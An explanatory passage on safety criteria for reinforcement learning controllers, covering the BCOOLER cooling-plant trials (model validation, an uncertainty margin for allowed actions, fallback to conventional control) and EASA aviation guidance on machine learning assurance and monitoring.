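It is also unclear whether this system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as reinforcement learning without confirmation from a public primary source, because the controller may instead have used predictive control, which plans with a model of the plant. The survey does count a later system for commercial buildings. That system's designers describe its core algorithm as similar to Google's.

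### Two commercial cooling plants

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe this later system, BCOOLER. They tested it on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Its documentation is unusually detailed and covers several separate decisions:

| Decision | Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
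| Deploy a new model | Average error on tests of known relationships | Not stated |
| Allow an action | Predicted reading plus one standard deviation is within its limit | Set for each reading |
| Withdraw control automatically | A limit broken by more than a "tolerable amount", or no action available | Amount not stated |
| Withdraw control manually | Either company is uncomfortable with the agent's recommendations | None |

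#### Testing a new model

BCOOLER retrains every day. The team had no accurate simulator for testing each new model, and ordinary prediction error was misleading. The conventional controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so a model that ignored the actions, and was therefore useless for choosing them, could still predict the recorded data well.

Luo and colleagues used expert knowledge and past data to collect a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce. Each test changes one setting and compares the predicted effect with the expected one. For example, if raising a chiller's temperature setting by 0.5°F should cut power use by 10 kW but the model predicts a cut of 2 kW, the prediction is off by 8 kW. Dividing this by a scale for the relationship, say 20 kW, gives an error of 0.4. The average error over all the relationships became the main factor in deciding whether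 to deploy a model.

This is a sensible way to catch a model that has learned the wrong thing, and it doesn't require observed failures. But it can only test relationships that the experts thought of, and a low average error can hide a large error in one of them.

#### Allowing an action

Every five minutes, BCOOLER considers up to 100,000 combinations of settings. It first excludes any that break one of 59 limits on the settings themselves, which it can check exactly. Another 24 limits apply to later readings, such as water temperature, so ten neural networks predict what those readings will be over the next 15 minutes. With a mean prediction μ, a standard deviation σ across the networks and an upper limit u, an action remains available only if

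$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

For example, if the limit is 45°F and the mean prediction is 44.2°F, the action is available when σ is 0.5°F but not when it is 1°F. Unlike the coefficient of variation, this rule doesn't depend on where zero falls on the reward scale.

One standard deviation is a small margin. If the actual reading were normally distributed with this mean and standard deviation, an action at the cut-off would break the limit about 16% of the time. The risk could be higher, because the disagreement between networks doesn't include ordinary randomness such as the weather.

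BCOOLER usually ranks the remaining actions higher if they have low predicted energy use and low uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, about 14 a day, it explores instead by raising the scores of uncertain actions. These actions must still pass the check on predicted readings.

The ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction after maintenance. A chiller's temperature sensor sometimes read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, whose reading was limited to 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a main reading of 45°F. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce a main reading of 47°F. All ten networks had learned from data from before the correction, so they could still agree on 45°F. The operator would have to rely on the automatic withdrawal of control or stop the agent until it had new data.

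#### Withdrawing control

The conventional controller runs the plant by default, and BCOOLER takes over only when an operator turns on a switch. The plant returns to conventional control if BCOOLER breaks a limit by too much or can't find an allowed action. A lack of allowed actions doesn't necessarily mean that conditions are dangerous. Several times, the team found that the limits contradicted each other or ruled out actions that the conventional controller routinely took, and they relaxed some of the limits.

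A loose criterion could be acceptable here partly because mistakes had mild consequences. The building managers tolerated small violations of the limits on readings. The fallback was the controller that normally ran the plant, so handing over to it mostly meant losing some energy savings, whereas a robot about to fall has no such easy alternative.

#### What the trials measured

At each site, BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded data from the two hours after each handover and compared energy use at similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building. It kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

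This is strong evidence that the whole system saved energy in these two buildings. It doesn't show how much any of the criteria contributed, because every BCOOLER day used the same safeguards. To measure the effect of the uncertainty margin, for example, the team would have needed to compare days with and without it. They considered such comparisons impractical in the time available. They also don't report how often BCOOLER lost control.

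### What aviation guidance asks for

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has published more detailed expectations for machine learning, but not yet for reinforcement learning. Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and to a lesser extent unsupervised learning. It covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA plans to address reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems later. EASA says the paper is not definitive guidance, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules are available.

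EASA will initially not accept learned components at the two highest levels of criticality, even if they use supervised learning. It will accept components that use unsupervised learning only at a low level of criticality. An operator can't avoid these limits by choosing a strict alarm threshold.

EASA published its first formal proposal, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that this proposal also leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places Issue 03 of the concept paper in a phase of work from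 2024 to 2027.

#### A failure rate too low to test

Aviation has a numerical safety target, but it applies to failures, not to a monitor's score. The target for large passenger aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026). Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, by the 3/n rule. The world's airlines would need almost 40 years to fly that long, based on Valentin and colleagues' figure of roughly 40 million commercial flights a year and assuming each lasts two hours. Developers therefore need evidence about how a component works as well as test results.

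Stefani (2026) interprets EASA's guidance as requiring applicants to show that they have verified a learned component across all relevant operating conditions. Testing every combination of conditions is hard. Ten conditions, such as wind and visibility, with five levels each produce almost 10 million combinations. Supporting a failure rate below 1% for each combination separately would take about 3 billion runs in total, without a failure.

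#### Three things to monitor

According to Valentin and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation during operation. Each has a rough counterpart among reinforcement learning metrics. A novelty score can check the inputs, the spread of proposed actions can check the outputs, and the Selby–Staley metric works on the policy's internal features. But the list doesn't set a safe limit for any of these scores.

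Dario and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of input check: whether conditions are within the intended operating range, and whether the data resemble the training data. For the warehouse robot, the first check might compare the floor temperature with a minimum of 3°C, below which ice could form. This would guard against clear ice, but only because someone had anticipated the hazard and installed a thermometer. The second check doesn't require a list of hazards, but it may miss clear ice if it uses only camera images.

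AMLAS, a method for building a structured argument that a learned component is safe, has a similar gap. It applies to supervised learning and doesn't directly address the problems of learning by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, and its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding.
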